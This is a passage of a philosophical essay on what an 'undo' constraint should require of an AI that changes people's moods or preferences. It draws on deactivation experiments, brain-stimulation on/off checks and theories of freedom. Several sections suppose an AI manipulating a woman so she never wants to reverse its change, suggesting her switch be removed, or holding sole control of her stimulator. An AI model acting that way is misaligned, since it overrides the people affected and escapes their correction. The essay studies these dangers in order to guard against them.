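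Someone who asks an addict every morning whether he wants his injection will hear yes for years, and might conclude that he has no motive to undo the change. But if she asks whether he wants a life with the drug in it, he will say no. His motive to undo the change has survived it, so if a cure exists, the addiction is reversible in practice.

Many people seem to be in a milder version of this position with their phones. The Hamilton Project (2026) summarises a field experiment in which self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for about a third of social media use on average. The researchers gave some participants a tool for limiting their own daily screen time, with no payment or obligation to use it. 89 percent used it, and participants were willing to pay to keep it afterwards. Counting only how often they opened the apps would not have revealed that they wanted to limit their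 use.

Asking about life as a whole solves the addict's case because he gives the same answer before and after the injection. But a change can also alter the global preference. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a case by the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines being married to Sam and devoted to his family, philosophy and mountain biking. He is offered a pill that will increase his lifetime satisfaction but remove all these desires, leaving him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would refuse the pill beforehand, and after taking it he wouldn't want to reverse the change, even on calm reflection about his whole life.

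The essay argues that the pill would be worse for him if he prefers not to take it. The best argument on the other side is that we often discount our future attitudes unfairly, and that his later self would be grateful. But unless he takes the pill, that later self never exists, so in refusing he neglects nobody's wishes. I find this persuasive for Arneson, who has a happy life already. It is less so for a severely depressed man who sees no point in treatment, because his gratitude after recovery would also be an attitude that only the treatment brings into existence. (One could answer that the depressed man still has wishes underneath that he is discounting, which may often be true, but somebody would have to find them.)

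We can't settle such cases by asking whether the person ever regrets the change, and Parfit has a short proof of this. One evening he can go to a party, or stay at home and read *King Lear*. Knowing what both would be like, he stays at home and never regrets it. Suppose we infer that staying at home gave him the better evening. If he had gone to the party, he might never have regretted that either, and by the same inference the party would have given him the better evening. The two evenings can't each be better than the other, so the inference is invalid.

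Ruth's case has the same form. She has never regretted her raised mood, but if the AI had left her alone, she might never have regretted that either. Her lack of regret is evidence only if she would have regretted the alternative.

Parfit's solution is to count the preferences a person would have had in each alternative and compare their strength. If he would have been only mildly glad to be at the party but very glad to be reading *King Lear*, then the evening of reading is better for him. This lets us say that another life would have been better for someone who is glad throughout the life she has. The rule is sensible for choosing between a party and a play, but it is a bad one for an AI that can adjust how glad people are, because the AI could make any change count as better by making Ruth gladder about it than the old Ruth could be about anything.

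The checker should therefore ask Ruth whether, knowing what each is like, she would rather have her life as a whole with the change or without it. The checker should ask this both when Ruth has the change and when she doesn't. If her answers conflict, the checker should not choose between them by measuring which one Ruth gives with more feeling.

### What happens when people have to choose or leave

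People who stay where they are out of inertia rarely describe it that way, so the evidence for it comes from experiments that change the default. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether we would plug into an "experience machine" that could give us any pleasant experience. Most people don't want to, and many philosophers have taken this as proof that people care about living in contact with reality. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, wondered whether people were only preferring the life they already had, so he reversed the scenario and asked them to imagine they were already in the machine and could leave.

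In De Brigard's version, someone tells you that you are connected to the experience machine now. In the wording quoted by the McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), it was all a mistake, someone else should have been connected, and the staff apologise. You can stay connected, and they will remove your memory of the conversation, or you can go back to your real life. De Brigard told some participants nothing about that life, others that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

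The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent of those who knew nothing about their real life wanted to go back, compared with 13 percent of the prisoners and 50 percent of the artists. If contact with reality mattered most to people, far more than half of the artists should have wanted to go back. De Brigard concludes that people value the status quo even if it is virtual, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he also mentions risk aversion.

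I'm not sure all of this is inertia. Anyone who unplugs loses everybody she knows, and it would be reasonable to give up a villa in Monaco for one's children, even virtual ones. Dan Weijers tried to reduce the pull of the respondent's own life by asking about a stranger called Boris. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5 percent of his 82 subjects thought Boris should choose the machine. Weijers also put Nozick's original question, which is about the respondent's own life, to 79 people, and far fewer chose the machine.

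These results suggest that a default can keep people in either state. They are weaker evidence about what people would do after leaving, since nobody in these studies left anything. A good time to ask Ruth would be when her stimulator's battery needs replacing, since the surgeon has to set the new one to something and can let her choose.

To find this out, we need people who could have left something but didn't until someone paid them to. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) studied such people in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users through adverts and asked each for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median was $100. Of the 61 percent who named less than $102, they randomly chose some to be paid $102 for staying off the site and used the rest as a control group. More than 90 percent of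 the paid group complied.

The paid group gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing improved slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall index. About 80 percent agreed that deactivation had been good for them. A month after the experiment ended, the paid group reported using the Facebook app 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group, whose average was 53 minutes.

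Allcott and colleagues also measured how much the month had changed people's minds about Facebook. Before it began, they asked everyone how much they would need to be paid to stay off the site in weeks 5 to 8, and they asked again after week 4. The control group's answers show how much the price would have changed anyway. Relative to that, the paid group's price fell by $14 to $18, or up to 14 percent.

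Some people in the experiment had been wrong about what leaving Facebook would be like, or had been staying out of habit, and only time away could show it. But after a month off, people still placed most of their original value on Facebook and wanted substantial payment to stay away. Nine weeks after the experiment, only 5 percent still had their accounts deactivated, against 2.5 percent of the control group. They had also become more likely to say that people would miss Facebook if they used it less. The same person could think the month had been good for her and still want to be back online, so a checker would need to ask about both.

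The reported fall in use is also somewhat doubtful. When the researchers looked only at iPhone users who read their usage from the phone's settings, the fall was 8 percent and no longer statistically significant.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, then randomly assigned 306 to abstain for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. For 84 percent of participants, the most frequent use of ChatGPT was productivity rather than company.

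The people who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Abstaining had no significant effect on their mood or broader psychological wellbeing. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations. Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer, but daily time on ChatGPT made no difference.

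When the abstainers were asked how their social lives had changed, 42 percent of their answers described little or no change. Perhaps nothing had changed for those people, but a small average effect is also easy to miss in one's own life. Someone who hasn't noticed that a tool makes her a little lonelier sees no reason to give it up, even if she isn't dependent on it and her standards haven't changed. Two weeks without the tool can give her the comparison she lacks.

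As with Facebook, people reported more of a change than their records showed. Abstainers said they were using AI less two weeks later, but among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly. The study lost a fifth of its participants before the end, more from the control group than from the abstainers. About 81 percent of the abstainers who finished had fully complied.

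Dropping out is a bigger problem in some other trials. According to ScienceBlog's *Two Week Digital Detox Makes Brain Feel 10 Years Younger, Study Finds*, only 119 of the 467 people who agreed to have the internet blocked on their phones kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The people who drop out may be those whose answers matter most, so a checker has to record who dropped out and not just average the answers of those who finished.

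The evidence on AI companions is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots. They chose to stop, so we can't infer from them what would happen if the people who stayed were made to stop. A paid trial with companion users would come much closer to Ruth's case than one with people who mostly want help with their work.

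### Going back alone, or together

In the Facebook experiment, each participant left while their friends stayed, so the $100 might measure how much people liked the site or how much they disliked being the only one missing from it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) separated the two by asking people to value four weeks without a platform under different conditions. They surveyed students at American colleges in 2023, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

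| Average value to users of keeping access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | $55 | $47 |
| The student leaves when the researchers have asked all other participating students to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| One choice decides for the student and all other participating students together | −$24 | −$6 |

A negative number means that the average user would pay to have everyone, including herself, off the platform. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay for this.

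Some notation helps explain why the sign changes. When others use TikTok, let u(1) be what a student gets from using it and u(0) what she gets from staying off it, both compared with a world where nobody uses it.

value of access when she alone would leave = u(1) − u(0) = $55

value of the platform's existing at all = u(1) = −$24

Subtracting gives u(0) = −$79. On average, using TikTok is a little worse than TikTok not existing, and not using it while others do is much worse. So each student keeps using it, although many would prefer that nobody did. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was the fear of missing out. To check their method, they asked other students about navigation apps. Those apps had a large positive value even if everyone were to lose them, so the method doesn't produce a trap for every product.

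The exact amounts are uncertain for two reasons. First, only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Even so, 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without it. Second, the joint exit never happened. The researchers had promised to run it at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but they never reached that share. The students gave the Instagram exit about a 45 percent chance of going ahead, so they had some reason to answer seriously, but nobody knows how they would have felt a month later.

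Parents deciding about AI seem to face a similar pressure. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how much parents would pay for unrestricted AI tools for their teenagers' education. In these experiments, social forces raised the amount by more than 60 percent, and demand grew with the share of other teenagers using the tools. According to Chicago Booth, some parents supported a ban on AI while allowing their own children to use it, and a fifth of these parents said they feared their children would fall behind.

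In a town where the AI has raised everyone's mood, private interviews with each resident could badly mislead the checker. All of them might truthfully say that they don't want their old mood back, while most would vote for the whole town to go back. The checker has to ask residents both whether they want their own old mood back and whether they want the whole town to go back. She also has to specify exactly who would go back, since the students' answers about TikTok changed by $63 depending on whether others were asked to leave separately or one decision covered them all.

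### Asking in both states

None of these experiments changed people as deeply as a brain stimulator can. A student who leaves TikTok for a month still judges by roughly the standards she had before. To find out whether a change has altered a person's standards, someone has to ask that person with the change in place and again without it. Brain stimulation makes this possible because a doctor can turn it off and on.

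Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose doing this routinely when patients with stimulators choose other treatments. In one of their fictional cases, a woman with Parkinson's disease has a stimulator that helps her movement but lowers her mood, and she then develops bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, she prefers a simpler operation that would leave the cancer in place, because she can't face the harder one. With it off, she feels more confident and is willing to have the surgeons try to remove the cancer. She understands everything and is competent to decide in both states, but the stimulation changes what she wants.

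Under the proposal, the clinician offers to change the device's setting, waits for the effect to wear off or build up, and asks the patient again. If the patient isn't competent in one state, that alone is a reason to try the other. If she is competent and gives the same answer twice, nobody needs to investigate further. Meier and D'Sa call differing answers an on/off discrepancy, and they list several ways to resolve it by settling who should make the final decision.

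The same procedure can be used to ask patients whether they want the stimulation itself, which shows how far their motive to undo it depends on whether it is on. Suppose an AI has used stimulation to raise the mood of 100 people. While the stimulation is on, 5 of them want their old mood back. With it off, 60 do. So 55 people lack the motive to undo the change only while the stimulation is on. The 40 who want the stimulation in both states are in the same position as the man with the tablets. It would be sensible to start half of the group with the stimulation off, so that the order of the questions doesn't produce the difference.

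A large difference doesn't tell us which answer is right. Meier and D'Sa point out that the patient has no neutral point of view from which to judge between them, because she is always either under stimulation or not. Patients often can't separate the influence of the current from their own reasoning, since they experience both as one coherent train of thought. Switching off the current doesn't bring back the earlier person exactly, because she now remembers being under stimulation. That memory is a drawback if we want a judgment unaffected by stimulation, but it helps here, since Ruth can't compare two moods if she remembers only one.

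The check works only if the patient can return to her earlier state quickly and without harm. The effects of deep brain stimulation usually fade within a few hours of switching it off. Drug effects take from a few hours to several weeks to fade, and Meier and D'Sa think the check is worth considering only for short-acting drugs. They consider it impracticable after electroconvulsive therapy or magnetic stimulation, whose effects outlast the treatment. Even with an implanted stimulator, years of current may make some effects permanent, so that the patient is still partly altered when she answers with the device off. She could then approve of the change with the device on and off, and the checker would wrongly conclude that her approval didn't depend on the change.

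Harm matters for the patient's sake and because it makes the answer unreliable. After an hour without his drug, Parfit's addict is in such pain that he would beg for it, whatever he thinks of his life as a whole. If the checker asked him then, he would appear to want the addiction both on and off the drug. People with stimulators for psychiatric illness are a hard case for the same reason, because switching off could cause extreme distress or put them in danger. Some people may also dread the return. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that in one of Weijers's studies, 9 percent of those who refused the machine gave reasons such as the prospect of getting out every two years being depressing.

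Ruth can also refuse the check. Meier and D'Sa say a clinician may inform a competent patient and recommend the check, but can't insist on changing her settings. A woman who is happy all day has little reason to volunteer for a week of her old mood, so the people with the least motive to undo a change may also be the least willing to find out why. The AI's designers can reduce this problem by including the first week off in what Ruth agrees to at the start.

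Many of the changes an AI could make to a person can't be switched off for a week so that someone can ask whether he wants them back. If a man came to believe conspiracy theories because a system kept showing them to him, no doctor can suspend those beliefs for an afternoon. A checker can still show him what he used to think, ask whether he wants to go back without presenting either answer as the default, and ask whether he would give up the theories if his new friends did. She will learn more if someone recorded, before he first saw the theories, what he wanted for his life and why, in his own words. Reading that record isn't the same as asking him with the beliefs switched off, but it is the closest substitute.

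## Deciding what an undo option nobody wants is worth

Suppose the checker has finished reviewing Ruth's case. The switch works, and in both moods she has said that she would rather keep the raised one. As far as anyone can tell, she will never want to go back. When the surgeon next replaces her battery, the AI suggests a simpler stimulator with no switch, because it has fewer parts that could fail. Would Ruth lose anything by accepting it?

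### The case for "nothing"

Economists usually value a menu by the option on it that the person likes best. An extra option then adds value only if the person would choose it. Ruth would choose the raised mood, so on this view a menu with both moods is worth no more to her than a menu with only the raised mood.

That is too quick for anyone who might change her mind. People pay extra for a train ticket they can cancel, though most of them expect to travel. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and later pick one thing from it. He proved that people who value flexibility in a certain way behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. They value menus like this:

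value of a menu = the sum, over every taste she might later have, of (chance of that taste) × (worth of the best option on the menu to someone with that taste)

Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that Ruth stays content, in which case staying as she is would be worth 10 to her and going back would be worth 2. There is a 5 percent chance that she tires of contentment, in which case staying would be worth 0 and going back would be worth 8.

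| Menu | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay only | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 | 9.5 |
| Go back only | 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 8 | 2.3 |
| Stay or go back | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 | 9.9 |

The full menu beats either option by itself, and the switch is worth the difference between 9.9 and 9.5, or 0.4.

If the AI refines the stimulation until nobody ever tires of it, the 5 percent chance falls to zero and the menu is worth 10 with or without the switch. The switch then adds nothing to the menu's value, though it works as well as ever. An AI that maximised this value would also have a bad incentive, because it could raise a menu worth 9.5 by 0.4 if it gave Ruth a switch, but by 0.5 if it made sure she never wanted one.

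The formula gives a sensible result for a cured illness, since nobody should spend money on a way to bring back appendicitis. It is less convincing for Ruth, because the AI produced the probability that makes her switch worthless. A drafter could instead use the probabilities from before the change, which would keep the switch's value at 0.4. But that would be its value to a Ruth who might have tired of contentment, and the drafter would need a reason to keep counting her.

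Kreps was describing how people choose, and Kenneth Arrow later proposed using this kind of model as an account of freedom. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, accepts it as an account of only part of freedom's value. Several other accounts would give Ruth's switch some value.

### Counting options

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed a way to rank menus by freedom that ignores preferences altogether. They assumed three things:

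- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options together offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Anyone who accepts all three has to rank menus by counting their options. Suppose there are four moods: old, raised, calm and lively. A menu with only the raised mood ties with a menu with only the calm one. Adding the old mood to each shows that {raised, old} ties with {calm, old}. {old} also ties with {lively}, and adding the calm mood to each shows that {calm, old} ties with {calm, lively}. So {raised, old} ties with {calm, lively}. The same steps work for any two menus of equal size, and a larger menu always ranks higher.

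On this rule, the switch is worth as much to a contented Ruth as to a miserable one. The standard objection is that counting ignores quality. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) note in *Freedom Counts* that a menu with one rotten apple ranks the same as a menu with one good apple. A worse problem for Ruth is that the AI could remove her switch and add two new settings, one slightly more cheerful and one slightly sleepier. Her menu would grow from two options to three, but she would have no way back. Some writers count only dissimilar options, but then somebody has to judge similarity, and that could be an AI.

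Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 that an added option matters only if a reasonable person might prefer it to everything already available. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2019) retells their example of a prisoner who learns that the guards will no longer lock his cell at night but will shoot anyone who steps outside. He has gained an option that isn't worth having. The same rule distinguishes Ruth from the man who keeps an illness away with tablets. No reasonable person would prefer the illness, so his ability to bring it back adds nothing. A reasonable person might well prefer an ordinary mood with some sadness to thirty years of contentment, so Ruth's switch counts even though she doesn't want it.

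It is hard to decide which preferences are reasonable. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, reviews the proposals and finds that none is generally accepted. One proposal counts a preference as reasonable if a large enough share of society holds it. An AI that had raised the whole town's mood could then make it unreasonable to want the old mood. Constanze Binder instead uses a person's own identities and deeper values. If these rank two options differently, preferring either one is reasonable. That would protect Ruth if, say, her identity as a sister favoured the old mood and her identity as an employee favoured the new one. Costella replies that people may not know how each of their values ranks the options, and that outsiders find this even harder to discover. A drafter could avoid some of these problems by having people who have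 never had the stimulation judge what is reasonable. They would probably agree about appendicitis, but they would disagree about borderline cases.

AI researchers' measures of side effects divide similarly. Relative reachability treats all states alike, much as Pattanaik and Xu treat options. Attainable utility is closer to Jones and Sugden because it uses goals, but the designer need not ask whether anyone could reasonably hold them. Unlike Kreps's formula, neither measure depends on what Ruth will actually want.

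### Refusing what one could have had

An option can also matter because it changes what a person is doing when she turns it down. The economist Amartya Sen compares two starving people. One has no food, and the other has food but refuses it for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second is better off overall, even though neither eats. He adds that one could describe this as a difference in what they do, because only the second is fasting, which requires having food she could have eaten.

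On this view, the switch lets Ruth choose to keep her mood rather than merely have it. But a person who has lost all appetite and skips dinner because it no longer occurs to her to eat isn't fasting either. If the AI has removed every reason Ruth might have had to go back, it is hard to say what she is refusing by not using the switch.

Costella's account helps to find where the line falls. Choosing can express what a person cares about, and for that she needs something to reject. Costella argues that an unchosen option adds to this value if it meets three conditions:

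- The person can compare it with her favourite.
- She is not indifferent between them.
- At least one of her concerns favours it, so it is not worse in every way she cares about.

Costella's main example is Bob, who prefers being a doctor to being a farmer. A new government closes every medical school, and Bob comes to prefer farming. Some of his concerns still favour medicine (the pay, perhaps), even if he now gives them less weight, so the lost career still meets all three conditions and he is less free without it. A ranking based only on satisfying his present preferences would count him as just as free as before.

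A checker could apply the third condition to Ruth. If she says that sad songs used to mean more to her, or that she was a better listener when she was sometimes unhappy, she still has concerns that favour the old mood, so she can express herself by keeping the new one. If she has no such concerns, the switch does not add to her self-expression. Costella recognises that society can shape the concerns themselves, as with a woman raised in a conservative community who finds a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect. The skirt might still contribute to her freedom, but not to her self-expression, and Costella leaves such cases unsolved. Ruth's would be one of them if an AI had changed what she cares about.

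Sher defends the worth of unused options without asking what they express. His example is Ann, who believes in loyalty to the government and, as everyone knows, would never criticise it. If free speech were valuable to Ann only when she used it, hardly anyone would object if the government took it away from her and let its opponents keep it. But most people would object strongly. We would also care whether we chose for ourselves or had a benevolent planner, who knew our preferences perfectly, choose the same things for us.

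One could reply that Ann's right protects everyone else, since taking it away might set a precedent and society needs people who are able to speak up, even if they rarely do. Similarly, a town that let the AI remove unused switches like Ruth's might find it removing others. Sher answers that taking Ann's right away would seem wrong even if it set no precedent (say, because a backlash made further restrictions less likely). He also warns against looking for a new benefit each time an old one turns out to be imaginary, because anyone who looks long enough will find one that seems to work.

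Sher's solution is to give a menu two values. Kreps's formula gives the flexibility value. The access value comes from being able to reach options with certain important features, whether or not anyone ever does. Sher proves that, under fairly weak conditions, anyone who cares about both values and nothing else must rank menus by a weighted average of the two. For example, a drafter might give flexibility a weight of 0.9 and access a weight of 0.1, and set the access value at 2 with the switch and 0 without it.

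| Chance that Ruth will want to go back | Combined value with the switch | Combined value without it | What the switch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 9.11 | 8.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 percent | 9.20 | 9.00 | 0.20 |

When the wish disappears, the switch keeps 0.20 of its worth. The 2 and the 0.1 don't come from the mathematics, and Sher says explicitly that both are value judgments. In the table, the best of the four situations is the one in which Ruth has a switch and never wants to use it. An AI that maximised the combined value would therefore have a reason to keep her switch, but it would still have a reason to remove her wish to use it.

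### Becoming free by giving up wishes

Thomas Hobbes would have seen no loss of freedom in removing the switch. He held that a free man is one who "is not hindered to do what he has a will to". *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit, 2009) retells an example from his dispute with Bishop Bramhall, in which a man decides against playing tennis, unaware that somebody has shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the door does not impede the man until he wants to play.

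Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if people are free whenever nothing blocks what they want, a prisoner need only "contract or extinguish" his wishes to become free. Berlin thought this absurd, and concluded that freedom depends on how many options are open to a person, including those the person never tries.

Pettit writes the disagreement as a sum. On Hobbes's view, the less likely someone is to run into interference, the freer she is:

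chance of interference = P(she stays) × P(someone stops her if she stays) + P(she goes back) × P(someone stops her if she tries to go back)

Suppose the AI has removed Ruth's switch and would certainly stop her from getting another. There is a 30 percent chance that she will try to go back, so the chance that the AI will stop her is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. If the AI then makes her content, the 30 percent becomes zero and so does the sum. On Hobbes's view she has become completely free, though the AI would still stop her if she tried to go back. On Berlin's view, the chance of being stopped has to be low both if she tries and if she doesn't, and it is still 1 if she tries. Like Hobbes's sum, Kreps's formula goes wrong for Ruth because it weights each option by the chance that she will want to take it.

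Some people reject Berlin's conclusion. Stoics and Buddhists have thought that getting rid of desires is a kind of liberation. The usual reply is that calling this state freedom can hide oppression. That seems a good reply when one party removed an option and then benefits from the other's contentment. It is weaker when applied to someone who took up Buddhism by choice.

Berlin's prisoner is locked in and gives up his wish to leave, whereas Ruth can still go back but the AI removed her wish to do so. Berlin's argument therefore explains why she should keep the switch but leaves it unclear whether she has already lost any freedom, which depends on what counts as interference. Pettit counts manipulating someone into avoiding an option, along with locking, jamming or hiding a door. If the AI removed Ruth's wish without her permission, it manipulated her into avoiding the way back, and she is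 less free even though her switch works. That conclusion does not cover the case where she knew about this effect and agreed to it, because the interference then had her permission.

Pettit then uses Berlin's argument against him. Suppose every door is open, but a doorkeeper could close any of them at will and leaves them open only because he likes you. If that made you free, you could free yourself from a hostile doorkeeper by flattering him until he softened. Pettit finds this as absurd as the prisoner's escape. His example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who can do a great deal because her husband Thorvald indulges her, but only while he is willing to let her.

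For Pettit, then, interference must stay unlikely even if the doorkeeper turns hostile. With two choices, four probabilities must be low: one for each choice if the doorkeeper is friendly, and one for each if he is hostile. Suppose Ruth's AI has sole control over her stimulator. The figures below are invented chances that it would block her.

| | While the AI is willing to indulge her | If it turned against her wishes |
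|---|---|---|
| She wants to stay as she is | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| She wants to go back | 0.01 | 0.90 |

If there is a 2 percent chance that the AI turns against her wishes, the overall chance that it blocks her is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 3 percent. Berlin could accept that, but Pettit could not, because of the two entries of 0.90. Even the 3 percent is misleading in Ruth's case, because a request to go back is what would turn the AI against her wishes, so its goodwill while she never asks is no evidence of how it would treat her if she did.

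Jonah Goldwater objects that Pettit's supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference, so we don't need a separate idea of domination. A drafter can leave this open because both theories support keeping control of the switch out of the AI's hands. An AI that keeps Ruth's settings where she can't reach them is arguably already interfering with her, and on Pettit's view it dominates her whether or not it interferes.

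### A paradox about the value of choice

Everyone agrees that having a choice often helps people get something better. Many liberals also think choice is valuable for its own sake, which would settle the matter in favour of the switch. Gustafsson argues that this belief leads to a contradiction. He compares buying insurance, skipping it, and getting it for free. A rational person might prefer to buy or to skip, depending on how she weighs money against risk, but any rational person would prefer free insurance to both.

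If choice is valuable for its own sake, Gustafsson argues, five conditions should hold:

- **Diversity.** If a rational person could prefer either of two options, a menu with both offers better freedom of choice than a menu with one.
- **Worse options.** Adding options that every rational person would rank below one already on the menu does not improve the freedom of choice.
- **Expansion.** Adding options never makes it worse.
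- **No choice.** Menus with a single option offer no choice, so none of them offers better freedom of choice than another.
- **Transitivity.** If one menu is at least as good in this respect as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

The contradiction takes seven steps.

1. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {free}, by Expansion.
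2. {buy, skip, free} is not better than {free}, by Worse options.
3. So the two are equally good.
4. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, by Expansion.
5. {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, by Diversity.
6. So {free} is better than {buy}, by Transitivity.
7. But {free} is not better than {buy}, by No choice.

Gustafsson proposes dropping Diversity because it is the only condition that implies that some menus offer better freedom of choice than others. Diversity also gives Ruth's switch its value, since a rational person could prefer either mood. If he is right, a switch she will never use is valuable only for what it might lead to, such as correcting a mistake.

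Each of the other conditions has critics. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would reject Worse options. He thinks it is good to shape the world by one's choices, and someone who picks the best of ten options has also turned down nine. Gustafsson imagines letting an employee lower her own salary to any figure she likes. She now has many more options to turn down, but it is implausible that the offer has given her anything valuable.

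Someone might instead reject Expansion because adding the free insurance makes a real decision trivial. Gustafsson replies that the free insurance might be only slightly better than the alternatives. If adding it caused a substantial loss, the larger menu would be worse overall, and it would be strange for a liberal to say that an extra good option had left people worse off.

Sen's work suggests an objection to No choice. He imagines planning to read *Cymbeline*. Being ordered to read it would reduce his freedom, but less than being ordered to read a book about a matinee idol. Gustafsson answers that Sen is talking about the freedom to lead the life one would choose, which is wider than freedom of choice. That seems right, but if living as one would have chosen is a separate freedom with its own value, a drafter can care about it even if freedom of choice has no value of its own.

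Jones and Sugden, who found an earlier paradox of this kind, think "the value of choice" can refer either to a menu's serving many reasonable preferences or to its requiring a person to make a significant decision. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction will return for the overall value that combines both. This reply is weaker than the rest of his case, because we have no reason to expect a combined value to satisfy a condition that one of its parts violates. {free} serves every reasonable preference better than {buy} does, so a value that includes serving preferences violates the No choice condition. Adding the free insurance makes the decision less significant, so a value that includes significance can violate Expansion.

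The paradox is therefore a good argument against treating freedom of choice as one quantity that always rises with good options. A drafter who writes "maximise Ruth's freedom of choice" into a constraint should not expect it to have a clear meaning. The paradox does not weaken Pettit's complaint about the doorkeeper, which is that Ruth depends on someone else's will.

### How people treat options they will not use

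Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare two men, Mr. Green and Mr. Yellow, who need the same minor operation. Each man's insurance plan lets him choose among certain hospitals, each scored for staff and comfort. For each pair of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan overall. In three comparisons, one plan offered two good hospitals and the other offered the same two plus a worse one.

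| The third hospital (staff, comfort) | Larger plan gives more freedom | Larger plan is better | Smaller plan is better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse (68%, 88%) | 66.9% | 40.7% | 14.5% | 44.8% |
| Bad (60%, 60%) | 63.9% | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.7% |
| Very bad (20%, 30%) | 55.2% | 24.6% | 27.6% | 47.7% |

Ferreira and colleagues estimate that 68 percent of participants judged freedom mainly by the number of options, as Pattanaik and Xu do, but only 16 percent judged the overall quality of a plan that way. As the third hospital got worse, fewer people thought it improved the plan, and more thought it made the plan worse. If people judge moods as they judge hospitals, they would probably value a way back to ordinary sadness more than a way back to severe depression.

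The main result is that 85 percent of participants valued freedom for its own sake at least once, meaning that they preferred a plan they thought was freer even though its best hospital was no better. However, that figure includes people who thought the smaller plan was both freer and better. In the comparison with the very bad hospital, such people must account for at least a quarter of the cases that Ferreira and colleagues counted. The participants were also judging imaginary plans for other people, and gave up nothing for the extra hospital.

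People sometimes pay too much to avoid losing an option. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely ran four experiments with a computer game in which players earned money behind different doors. When neglected doors were set to disappear, players spent effort and money to keep them open, even if they had little interest in what was behind them. The last experiment suggested that players disliked losing the doors more than they wanted flexibility. If so, a person's being upset to lose an undo switch is weak evidence of what it is worth to her.

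Ferreira and colleagues review laboratory studies in which some people wanted fewer options. In one, more than a quarter of participants preferred to have tempting options removed from their menus. In another, people valued a menu less than their favourite item on it, perhaps because they feared choosing wrongly.

Being able to undo a choice can also make people less fond of what they have. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), let photography students keep some of their prints. Students who could later change their minds liked their prints less than students who could not, though they had not expected the opportunity to make any difference. In a further study, most participants wanted the opportunity anyway. Gilbert and Ebert proposed that it interferes with the way people normally come to like what they are stuck with. Ruth may have less to lose from having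 a switch, because the stimulator keeps her mood up whether or not she has come to terms with it. The findings may therefore give a wellbeing-promoting AI less reason to remove her switch than to remove other people's.

In *Harmful Options*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that an option can do harm even if nobody takes it. He imagines a computer game with an always-visible corridor that bypasses every enemy and leads straight to the goal, and argues that even a player who resolved never to use it would enjoy the game less. He also imagines a Devil who ruins a man's life by making him offers that he always refuses. One reader reported that the ventilation shafts in the game *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* have a similar effect to the corridor. Another pointed to later research that found no significant general effect of having more options on people's satisfaction, so these harms may be limited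 to particular kinds of option.

The corridor bothers the player because part of him wants to take it. Suppose the AI had cured a man of heavy drinking and left him a button that would bring the craving back. If he still half wanted to drink, the button might trouble him every evening, whereas Ruth goes months without thinking of hers. The people a way back would hurt most are often those most likely to use it. A drafter who removed switches to prevent this harm would mainly be taking them from people who still had some motive to undo the change.

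## Choosing what the constraint should require

A drafter has to write the constraint before the AI changes anyone, when nobody knows which changes will go well. Since its purpose is to limit the damage from the AI's mistakes, a sensible way to compare possible constraints is to ask how many bad changes each would leave in place and how many good ones it would forbid. (A way back may also have some worth to people who never need correcting, but that is a weaker reason for a rule.)

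The constraint could take three obvious forms. A *path rule* requires a working way to undo a change. An *asking rule* requires a real chance that someone will ask to undo it. A *correction rule* requires a high correction chance, which is the chance that someone undoes a bad change.

### Four changes and three rules

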